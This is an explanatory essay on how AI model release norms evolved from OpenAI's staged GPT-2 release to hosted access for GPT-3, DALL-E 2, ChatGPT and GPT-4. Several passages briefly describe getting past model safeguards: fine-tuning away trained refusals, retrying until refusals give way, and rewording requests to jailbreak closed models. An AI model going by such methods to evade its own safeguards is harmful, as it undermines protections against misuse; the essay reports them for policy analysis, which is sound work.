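# How release norms for frontier AI models have changed since GPT-2

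## What a release norm is and what could make it change

A release norm is what AI developers and the people who judge them consider the proper way to make a model of a given capability available. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text by predicting the next word, because it feared malicious uses. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described the decision as an "experiment in responsible disclosure". Models far more capable than GPT-2 are now free to download.

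Training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who can now train a slightly better model in three hours for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

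Withholding a model was an unusual and contested practice in 2019, so later changes in release norms did not start from a settled custom of caution. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) called OpenAI's decision unusual because AI researchers ordinarily shared their trained models, and reported that most academics in language processing disliked it. A few groups did follow OpenAI's lead. OpenAI's six-month update, published in August 2019, reports that Hugging Face chose not to release the large GPT-2 model, and that a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of GROVER, a similar model.

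### What a developer hands over

A trained model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it by training it further (fine-tuning). Open-weight release means publishing the weights for anyone to download. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's computers, and users send requests to the model through a chat window or an API (an interface for other software). Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes three things a developer can publish or keep: the model itself, the material outsiders need to assess its risks (such as evaluation results and details of the training data), and the material they need to build a copy (such as the training code).

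A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, tighten its filters, close accounts or switch the system off. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary at the publication of the weights, because the developer then loses all of these options. Platforms such as GitHub can still delete copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, considers this a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined one can find a copy that somebody has stored or reposted. A developer therefore cannot reverse an open release, although it can release a closed model's weights later. A host can also fix a flaw for every user at once, while a developer that has published its weights depends on users to install the new version.

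Safeguards are measures against misuse of a released model, and only some of them remain once the developer publishes the weights. Account checks, monitoring and filters on requests run on the developer's side, so someone who downloads the weights avoids them. Trained refusals, a model's learned tendency to decline harmful requests, are part of the weights, but a downloader can train them away. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, this takes only a small number of harmful examples, and an attacker can get the model to produce them. Sometimes retraining is unnecessary. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute ran hacking tasks on DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. The model occasionally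 refused, and the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

Staged release and restricted release both limit access. In a staged release, the developer publishes smaller versions first, or gives access to more users step by step, and looks for harm between steps. It can stop at any step, but it cannot take back weights it has already published. In a restricted release, only selected organisations get the model. The developer can revoke hosted access at any time, but if it sends out the weights, it has to trust the recipients not to share them. Solaiman considers this unreliable because researchers share files within their circles. Leaks can also cut a staged release short. In 2022, Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days.

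### The gradient, and what it leaves out

Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, arranges six release options on a gradient from closed to open, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Outsiders can audit and study a more open system more easily, but its developer has less control over its risks.

| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still control | Example |
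|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know that the model exists | Everything | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Use what the developer has released so far | The timing and content of later stages | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Send requests through an app or website | Filters, accounts, withdrawal | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Send requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tune | The same, with limits on each user's volume | GPT-3 |
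| Downloadable | Run and alter the model themselves | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The same, and inspect the training data and code | Very little | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

This describes the forms of release well, but it works less well as a single scale of permissiveness, and Solaiman herself says that it does not capture every detail of a release. Staged release is defined by timing, while the categories next to it in the table are defined by form. Developers also choose the users separately from the form, since they can offer a hosted model, an API or a download either to a selected group or to the public. It seems better to treat permissiveness as having at least five dimensions: who gets access, in what form, after what delay, after what testing, and with what published documentation.

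The form of a release and the breadth of access can move in opposite directions. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 as a free download after a nine-month delay. Three years later, anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT, but OpenAI kept its weights private, so access was much wider while the form was more closed. Solaiman's survey finds that closed and limited access became more common for language models across the industry after GPT-2, especially among large companies, though models with fewer than six billion weights mostly stayed towards the open end. Whether norms seem to have tightened or loosened up to 2022 therefore depends on whether one looks at the form of release or the number of users.

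Testing and documentation vary separately from both, even between models that ended in the same row of Solaiman's table, such as Meta's Llama 4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Many companies now publish a safety framework, a policy that names capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the company says it will strengthen its safeguards or hold back). Meta had such a framework when it published the weights of its Llama 4 models in 2025, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that it gave no public assessment of the models against it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, more gradually. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, selected security partners evaluated the model first, broader access and an API followed, and the full weights came out only after safety evaluations.

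A model's availability also differs from how easily people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally cost at least $200,000, and those for DeepSeek v3 about $256,000. Few individuals could afford that hardware, although they could rent it. By contrast, malicious users with hardly any computer skills can use a closed model through a well-designed chat window, so a closed model may reach more people who might do harm than a free download does.

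### Learning and shifting baselines

Suppose a developer releases a model when it expects the release to cause less harm than the maximum it will accept. Real decisions are messier, but this rule helps separate the possible explanations for a change in norms, because some involve a change in the expected harm and others a change in how much harm the developer will accept.

Justified updating means changing a judgement of risk because of evidence, and by about as much as the evidence warrants. In terms of the rule, the developer's estimate of expected harm changes because it has learned something about the world, while the amount of harm it will accept stays the same. A developer that looks for misuse and finds little has a reason to worry less, but how much less depends on how likely the search was to find any misuse that existed. Dropping all concern after a cursory search would not be justified.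 Updating can also lead to more caution, when tests reveal unexpected abilities.

A shifting baseline is a change in what counts as normal or acceptable because the recent past has become the standard of comparison, without evidence that the risk is lower. The idea comes from *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), in which the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks it finds at the start of its career as the natural state and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts from the depleted stocks and does the same. Pauly later described this in *The Solutions Journal* as a form of collective amnesia, in which people commonly ignore the baselines of earlier generations.

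Suppose a fish stock shrinks by a fifth in each generation of scientists. Each generation sees a moderate decline, but after five generations only about a third of the fish remain (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Every measurement is correct. The error comes entirely from measuring each decline against the stock at the start of that generation instead of the original stock. A partial remedy is to use the anecdotes that Pauly's title refers to, which are old accounts of catches that scientists had tended to disregard as data.

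With AI releases, people may lose sight of how much total risk they have come to accept. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 conference paper, contrasts judging a new model against a world without modern AI systems with judging it against a world that already contains the most risk-enabling models available. It warns that under the second baseline, each model can look safe while the combined risk from all of them grows unacceptable. The parallel with fish is imperfect because biologists can count fish, at least roughly, but nobody can measure the risk of an AI-assisted attack that has not happened. A shifted baseline also describes only how people arrived at a norm and doesn't prove that the norm is wrong, since they may have drifted by habit into a policy that good evidence would have supported anyway.

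### Explanations that are neither

A norm can also loosen because changed circumstances have made a release less risky, even if the developer's opinion of what the model could do in 2019 stays the same. One such change is better safeguards, at least for hosted models. Another is that the capability is already available elsewhere. Withholding GPT-2 today would protect nobody, because a hobbyist can train an equivalent model for $73. The general argument is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. It depends heavily on the open-closed lag, the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and in an open-weight one. The research institute Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026, and AISI measured four to seven months for hacking ability. With lags that short, keeping weights private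 mostly delays the spread of a capability.

The availability argument can be correct for each release and still raise the baseline for the next. A capability is often available because somebody released it a few months earlier, perhaps on the same grounds. Each developer accurately judges how much its own release adds, but the total capability available to the public keeps rising.

Competitive pressure, by contrast, may lead a developer to release a model it still believes is dangerous. In the simple rule, expected harm exceeds what the developer would like to accept, but it publishes anyway because holding back would put it at too great a disadvantage. If its rivals will publish a comparable model anyway, it loses users by holding back and prevents little harm, even if every company would prefer that all of them waited. Zhang names competitive and geopolitical pressure as a disincentive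 to restraint by any single developer. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, explains the openness of firms such as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba as a market strategy in a contest for technological leadership. That is a plausible motive for publishing weights, but it does not show that competition overrode these firms' judgement, because they may not have thought their models were dangerous.

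The remaining explanation is that new developers arrive with different policies, while existing developers keep theirs. If five developers withhold a certain kind of model and five newcomers publish theirs, the published share rises from zero to half. There is some evidence of this. Solaiman found that the most prominent fully open systems came from organisations founded on a principle of openness, such as EleutherAI, which had no earlier policy of restraint to relax. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous for open-weight release. Newcomers may also adopt some of the norm later, as appears to have happened with the stepwise release of GLM-5.3.

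Several of these explanations can hold for one decision. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had deliberately fine-tuned the models for misuse and reported that they stayed below its high capability thresholds. Justified updating requires this kind of evidence. Zhang reports that on a test of practical know-how in biology, the larger model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model, and that open-weight models from DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, already did about as well. OpenAI's researchers nonetheless concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. OpenAI also faced competition from Alibaba's Qwen, which that month led the open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking. Anyone who compared gpt-oss only with the Chinese models of that summer, and never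 with what people could do in 2019, had also shifted the baseline.

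## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and released them one at a time over nine months, starting with the smallest. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, or weights. Larger versions tended to write more coherent text, so OpenAI expected them to be more useful both to ordinary users and to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Also published | OpenAI's main grounds |
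|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text | It feared misuse of the larger models |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models, a simple detector | Many others could already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | Technical report, a template agreement for sharing models | It had seen useful applications and no misuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector, a summary of the model's limits and biases | The gain in credibility was small, and it had no strong evidence of misuse |

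OpenAI's early posts gave the first three model sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. In February 2019 it had no staged release schedule and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the idea of a staged release in May. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes this as a revision of OpenAI's original stance.

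### The February statement and the headlines

In February, OpenAI named four malicious uses it could imagine for a system like GPT-2: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and expected some other researchers to be able to reproduce and publish the model. It expected that withholding the weights would limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications.

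The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in that statement. Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, attributed it to OpenAI in the Independent the next day, although the passages he quoted from OpenAI mention only "concerns" about deceptive, biased or abusive language. OpenAI did contribute to the coverage. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, it had emailed selected journalists in advance under embargo, which is a common practice, and a wave of alarming headlines followed on 14 February. Griffin (2019), in *AI deemed 'too dangerous to release' makes it out into the world*, was still using the phrase when the full model came out in November.

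OpenAI claimed that the risk of releasing GPT-2 was uncertain and that a delay was worth trying. A harmless release is compatible with that claim, though it would have disproved the stronger claim in the headlines, that the model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI's position was therefore more reasonable than the headlines suggested, but also harder to refute.

### What OpenAI checked between steps

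For the May release, OpenAI said it had weighed how easily various users could get coherent text out of each model size and how much human help this took. It also considered how soon others might build and publish something similar, what uses it had seen, what experts inferred about uses it could not see, and the demand for beneficial uses. It concluded that the 355-million-parameter model carried more risk than the smallest one but substantially less than the full model, and that many others could already train an equivalent model.

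Beneficial uses of GPT-2 accumulated over the summer. OpenAI's technical report on the staged release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), lists a tool that completes programmers' code, research on grammar correction at Grammarly, a text adventure game and an experimental system for answering medical questions.

OpenAI also shared the larger models with four research institutions before it published them. Cornell University studied how readers respond to GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Texas at Austin studied how well software can detect the text, and the University of Oregon studied the model's biases. Under the standard agreement, a partner had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send it any manuscript 30 days before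 submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The partners' evidence was therefore not fully independent, but some of it was unfavourable to release.

In August, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change this. OpenAI could have halted the process at any stage, but it did not say which findings, or how much misuse, would be enough, so outsiders could not tell in advance when it should. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that real cases of misuse would affect the timing and would oblige OpenAI to alert the people affected. They also admitted that weighing harms against benefits before publication had been difficult, and called for a principled way to do it.

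### How credible readers found the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the organisation Politiwatch ran two rounds of surveys. In the first, a person selected the most readable of GPT-2's attempts to continue a real New York Times article, as a propagandist might. Readers found the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to that for the real article. OpenAI's August post reports that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones.

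In the second round, no one selected the stories by hand. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, prompting them with the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program then removed stray material such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

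| Model | Mean credibility score | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

Each step up in model size roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the second step raised credibility less than a third as much as the first. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. OpenAI wrote in November that this made it more inclined to release the full model. By then anyone could download the 774-million-parameter version, so a propagandist who switched to the full model would gain, on average, only 0.19 points in credibility. Withholding the full model would prevent little additional deception and would deny researchers and other users the best version.

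The argument is sound, but it depends on which model the full model is compared with. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter model, the largest available until August. In August, OpenAI had called the absolute credibility scores in the first survey a reason for more caution, but released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post. In November, it based its case for releasing the full model on the increase in credibility over the 774-million-parameter model.

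The measurement also has limits. Kreps and McCain expected the gap between the two largest models to become statistically significant with more respondents. The full model's advantage lay more in its best stories than in its average ones. Of 200 readers, 19 gave it top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. Someone who publishes only the best output might therefore gain more than 0.19 points, although the first survey, in which a person picked the best output, found little difference between the two models. All the stories in the second survey came from one news item, so the scores may not hold for other subjects or other kinds of text, such as phishing emails.

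The readers' comments were less reassuring than the small increase. Many could not follow the story's logic, and some suspected fake news, but none wrote that they thought a machine had produced it. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall.

### Extremist propaganda and detection

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie at the Middlebury Institute studied whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their own purposes. They fine-tuned it separately on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing and compared the vocabulary and topics of the resulting texts, which fell into clear groups by ideology. The models sometimes drifted off topic, and one trained on far-right manifestos produced a passage attacking Christianity before returning to its usual themes. The study showed that GPT-2 could be used to generate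 extremist propaganda, but not that any extremist group was doing so or that the propaganda would persuade anyone. OpenAI reported the result in November and released the model anyway, so a partner's evidence that misuse was possible was not enough to stop the release.

Reliable detection of GPT-2's output would have limited the damage from misuse. OpenAI's first detector, from May, relied on the frequency of words and word pairs. On a mix of half human and half machine-written texts, it classified 88% correctly when the machine texts came from the smallest model, but only 74% when they came from the largest. Guessing would get 50%. By November OpenAI had built a better detector on RoBERTa, a language model that analyses text instead of writing it. The new detector recognised the full model's output with about 95% accuracy.

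OpenAI had written in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose a website receives 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by a machine, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 95 of the machine's posts but also flags 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so people wrote about five out of six flagged posts. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about ten.

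Opponents can also adapt by fine-tuning the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors fell to 76%. The Middlebury team found that fine-tuning made GPT-2's text much harder for GROVER's detector to recognise. But the detector almost never mislabelled human writing, so the team argued that even one or two flagged texts in a hundred from the same source would justify suspicion.

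OpenAI also used this work to argue for release. A detector trained on a large model's output also recognised text from smaller models, but one trained on a small model's output did worse on text from larger models. Defenders who could already train detectors on the full-size model's output would therefore be better prepared if somebody else built a copy. OpenAI also published its detector, acknowledging that this would help people evade it.

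### Watching for misuse

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible misusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was people with little skill, who might act from ideology or curiosity. The middle tier was people with moderate programming ability, who could build a spam tool. The top tier was "advanced persistent threats", well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-backed hackers. OpenAI monitored public forums, including anonymous ones with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, because the two lower tiers often plan their campaigns there.

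OpenAI found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly for spam and phishing, but no sign that they had written code or instructions for doing so. They showed little technical understanding. OpenAI attributed the discussion to publicity around the February announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. OpenAI concluded that the two lower tiers of threat actors posed a less immediate threat than it had thought, and in November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

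This is meaningful evidence about amateurs and small-time spammers, since OpenAI looked where they would probably have left traces. It is much weaker evidence about state-backed groups, which OpenAI considered the most likely to have both the means and the motive. OpenAI wrote that it could not devote significant resources to countering them and relied on outside partners and specialists, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The monitoring also covered only the smaller versions, because OpenAI had not yet released the full one to the public.

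### Those who copied the model, and those who copied the caution

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Their decisions about publishing differed.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that the work took about 200 hours and cost him only €600 to €800, because Google had given him free use of its processors. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to. After talking with OpenAI and other researchers, he kept it private. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, Crootof (2019) explains that he did so to help establish norms for responsible release.

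Leahy's restraint had little practical effect, because his copy of GPT-2 was poor. With OpenAI's help, he tested how well it predicted text and published the results in an *Addendum*. On one standard test, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 109.47, compared with 8.63 for GPT-2. He doubted that his copy was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released, although he thought that others might use it as a shortcut to a better model. His decision is better evidence of the norm's influence than of the model's danger. He was a student who had set out to defy OpenAI, and he changed his mind after a few conversations.

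Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, made the opposite choice in August and put their model's weights online. *OpenGPT-2* reports that neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted GROVER's published code, rebuilt GPT-2's training data from links on Reddit, and used about $50,000 of computing, which Google again provided. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. They argued that withholding such a model protected nobody because so many people could build one, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

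A comparable full-size model was freely available more than two months before OpenAI published its own. A norm of withholding replicated models works only if every group that replicates one follows it, and in this case one group did not.

Several companies and research groups adopted some of OpenAI's caution. GROVER's developers studied how people might misuse their model, discussed this with other researchers, and gave some of them early access. The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator because this matched the size of the public versions of GPT-2 and GROVER, so its limit would have risen whenever OpenAI or the GROVER team released something larger.

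In August 2019, meanwhile, the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was withholding. By November others had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI acknowledged this but said it had kept to its original plan to give the community a test case of a complete staged release. By then the delay was useful mainly as a demonstration, because models of that size were already in circulation.

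### The dispute over openness

The first objection was about publicity. The academics whose disapproval Howard reported saw nothing special in GPT-2 and thought OpenAI was withholding it to generate media hype. In November, Gizmodo quoted the researcher Delip Rao as saying that OpenAI had not spent enough time proving the model was dangerous. His criticism was fair as applied to February, when OpenAI's public case rested on hand-picked samples and a list of imagined uses, because the partner studies came later.

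In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford, made a more systematic case for release. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it. A deceptive technology loses much of its power once people know what it can do, so he wanted as many people as possible to learn about it. His example was Photoshop, which became widespread without the chaos some had feared, because everyone knows photographs can be fake.

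The analogy depends on people becoming sceptical quickly enough. OpenAI also wanted the public to become more sceptical, but wanted to give people time. The Cornell readers explained away errors, which suggests that people had not adjusted much by 2019, though it does not show that they would fail to adjust later. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, questioned the widespread assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

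Zhang also argued that researchers advance quickly because they can build on each other's models, and that they need access to check surprising claims. If a laboratory as influential as OpenAI stopped sharing, others might follow. Crootof, a law professor, added that a company could exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that served its own interests. She proposed that developers disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can judge whether the reasons are credible. OpenAI had done much of this. It also shared its models with the four partners, which allowed some outside research to continue, but only at institutions that had negotiated an agreement.

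Zhang and OpenAI disagreed less than the titles suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay could be sensible for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date. Three months later, OpenAI adopted a staged release but set no fixed dates.

The critics were largely right about the facts of replication. OpenAI had foreseen replication in February, and it argued that delay has value even if others eventually catch up. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that large models help defenders, but replied that publishing them also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable. OpenAI cited better detection as one reason for releasing the full model in November, which brought it closer to Cohen's view.

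Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was not particularly useful for GPT-2, because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent: "People will see staged release as an alternative option." Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the attempt to design a gradual process but questioned the fanfare. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the release on similar grounds to Huyen's, saying that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that, since none existed, OpenAI had to create one. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a 2024 essay in which Clark compared the subject to financial trading, where people can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

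### From one case to a general norm

OpenAI hoped to turn its example into a shared practice through the Partnership on AI, an organisation whose members include AI companies and research groups. The two held a discussion on publication norms in March 2019 and in June began a joint project on approaches such as staged release and internal review. Some members tried early versions of the process, including the software company Salesforce, which used it when it decided to publish its language model CTRL. Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's director of research, called the GPT-2 release a useful experiment that had revealed how many details a developer needs to get right.

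The project had still not published its conclusions when the full GPT-2 came out. According to a retrospective on 2019 from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers were initially critical, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the effort, even if they did not think GPT-2 itself especially risky. The retrospective also notes that the year ended without agreement on firm norms. Crootof listed questions that such norms would have to cover, including how likely, severe and lasting a harm might be and what benefits would be lost by not publishing. There was still no settled answer on whether the researchers, their institution or an outside body should weigh these questions.

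Practical obstacles made coordination harder. Each sharing agreement took detailed negotiation, and every additional partner increased the chance of a leak. Laboratories also kept unpublished work secret from one another. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon others would release something similar, and afterwards it struggled to learn how far replication efforts had progressed. Solaiman and colleagues recommended better communication channels between laboratories because the effect of withholding a model depends on what others do.

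In August 2019 OpenAI predicted that the issues with large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". Solaiman and colleagues expected the text of larger models to become harder to detect. It was still difficult to get convincing messages out of GPT-2 in bulk without a person checking them, but they expected language models to take less skill and fewer resources to use, for good or ill. They thought this would eventually lead somebody to build a public interface for producing text at scale, which unskilled people could misuse, though they could not predict when.

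## What replaced withholding between 2020 and 2025

In June 2020, seven months after publishing the full GPT-2, OpenAI itself began offering access to its successor, GPT-3, through an interface of that kind. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Outside developers could send the model text and get text back, but the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers.

Over the next five years, the companies with the most capable closed models generally kept the weights private and let more and more people use the models. Other groups published weights, some on principle and some for business reasons, and one widely copied model leaked. Hosted and downloadable models need separate explanations because most of the controls a host has stop working once someone downloads the model.

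### GPT-3 and the waiting list

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing GPT-3. Sales would help pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model, and hosting would make it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI called hosted access "inherently safer" because the company could widen access over time, whereas it could not adjust access to an open model that turned out to have harmful uses. It contrasted this with GPT-2, where a key concern had been malicious use, which would be hard to prevent after publication.

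The commercial reason came first on that list, but an API served both revenue and safety, so choosing one does not reveal which mattered more to OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that a company that had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse now wanted to sell the technology. More generally, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026) reports that some observers noted that developers became secretive just as their models became economically useful. This timing is a reason to discount OpenAI's account of its motives, but the safety argument can still be correct.

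Access was at first limited to a private beta, which included companies such as Reddit and the education firm Quizlet, as well as researchers at the Middlebury Institute, which had already studied extremist uses of GPT-2. OpenAI reviewed every application built on GPT-3 before it went live, asking how open-ended and risky it was, who would use it and how its developer planned to deal with misuse. In September 2020, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

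VentureBeat reports that by March 2021, while GPT-3 still had a waiting list, it was producing 4.5 billion words a day in more than 300 apps. OpenAI ended the waiting list in November 2021, 17 months after the launch. The staged release of GPT-2 had taken nine months, after which anyone could download the weights. GPT-3 took almost twice as long, and at the end the public could still use it only through OpenAI. OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-3 than with GPT-2 on both counts, so the first change in release norms after 2019 was not a relaxation.

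OpenAI (2021) attributed the opening to progress with safeguards. The company had trained new versions of the model to follow instructions better, built a free content filter, and gained experience in reviewing applications and monitoring for misuse. It did not say how much misuse the filter or the monitoring had caught, so outsiders could not judge whether the safeguards were good enough to justify wider access.

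### What a host can and cannot control

Reviewing applications lets a host reject products whose design makes them easy to abuse, or ask for changes. OpenAI's suggestions included having a person check the output, limiting its length and restricting the topics. But a reviewer relies largely on what applicants say they intend, so the review will miss an applicant who lies. It also does little to control what the customers of an approved product do. Review takes staff time, so it is practical for hundreds of products but not for millions of individual users.

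Content filters can handle that volume because software checks each request or answer. They work best on text that is obviously harmful. A phishing email may read exactly like a genuine message from a bank, which leaves a filter that sees only the text with little evidence to tell them apart. OpenAI's system could not reliably distinguish harmful sexual content from acceptable sexual content, so in 2021 the company banned the whole category. It also banned political campaigning and more obvious misuses such as spam and malware. A ban on a whole category is simple to state, but it rules out legitimate uses and still needs a filter to enforce it.

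Monitoring lets a host notice patterns that no single request would reveal, such as one account asking for a thousand slightly different reviews of the same product. The host can then close the account, but by then the user already has some of the text and may come back under another name. Amateurs are probably easier to stop this way than a well-funded group with many accounts.

Trained refusals need no staff and apply to every request. However, TIME noted in 2024 that many people had found ways to "jailbreak" closed models, or get around their safeguards, often by rewording a request. A host can respond to each new jailbreak by retraining the model or adding a filter, and can withdraw the model if that fails. This ability to correct mistakes is the best argument for hosted access, because the developer does not have to foresee every kind of misuse before launch.

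All these controls apply only to the host's own model. If a similar model is available for download, someone OpenAI refuses can use that instead and lose only the difference in quality between the two.

### From waiting lists to ChatGPT

OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, to a growing number of users in stages. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in March 2022. It admitted 1,000 people a week from April, and a paid version in the summer brought in more than a million users. It dropped the waiting list in September, when more than 1.5 million people were making over two million images a day. When it opened an API in November, it reported more than three million users.

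OpenAI had also removed the most explicit images from DALL-E 2's training data. Unlike a filter on requests, this type of safeguard doesn't depend on how the user words the request, because a model trained on few examples of something is worse at producing it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without a waiting list, calling it a research preview and saying it wanted feedback on the model's strengths and weaknesses. The public had waited 17 months for GPT-3 and about six for DALL-E 2.

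Two years before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI explained how it would review products built on GPT-3. It warned that applications were "especially susceptible to misuse" if they let people generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts without friction. ChatGPT came close to fitting that description, although OpenAI limited how fast people could use it. Users did not have to explain what they wanted it for. OpenAI had given up control over users' purposes and now relied on refusals, filters and monitoring.

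Replacing withholding with safeguards that could be adjusted after release may have been reasonable. The 2020 version of GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, while ChatGPT was trained to decline some requests. Users found ways around its refusals within days, and OpenAI kept the service running and adjusted the model. OpenAI may have done this because it trusted its ability to correct mistakes, or because it had become used to a certain level of misuse.

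OpenAI kept releasing models gradually after GPT-2, until it launched ChatGPT. It had released GPT-2 in increasingly large versions, whereas it opened GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 to increasingly large groups of users. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argues that gradual release never caught on after GPT-2 and that the industry chose to secure its models and then ship them. This describes ChatGPT and much of what came later, but not GPT-3 or DALL-E 2.

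### GPT-4 and the move to private testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, spent more than six months making it safer, and released it on 14 March 2023. More than 50 outside experts tried to make the model produce harmful output, a practice called red-teaming, and OpenAI used their findings to train it to refuse more requests. OpenAI published the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and how the developer tested for and reduced them. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use GPT-4 on the first day, while developers joined a waiting list for the API.

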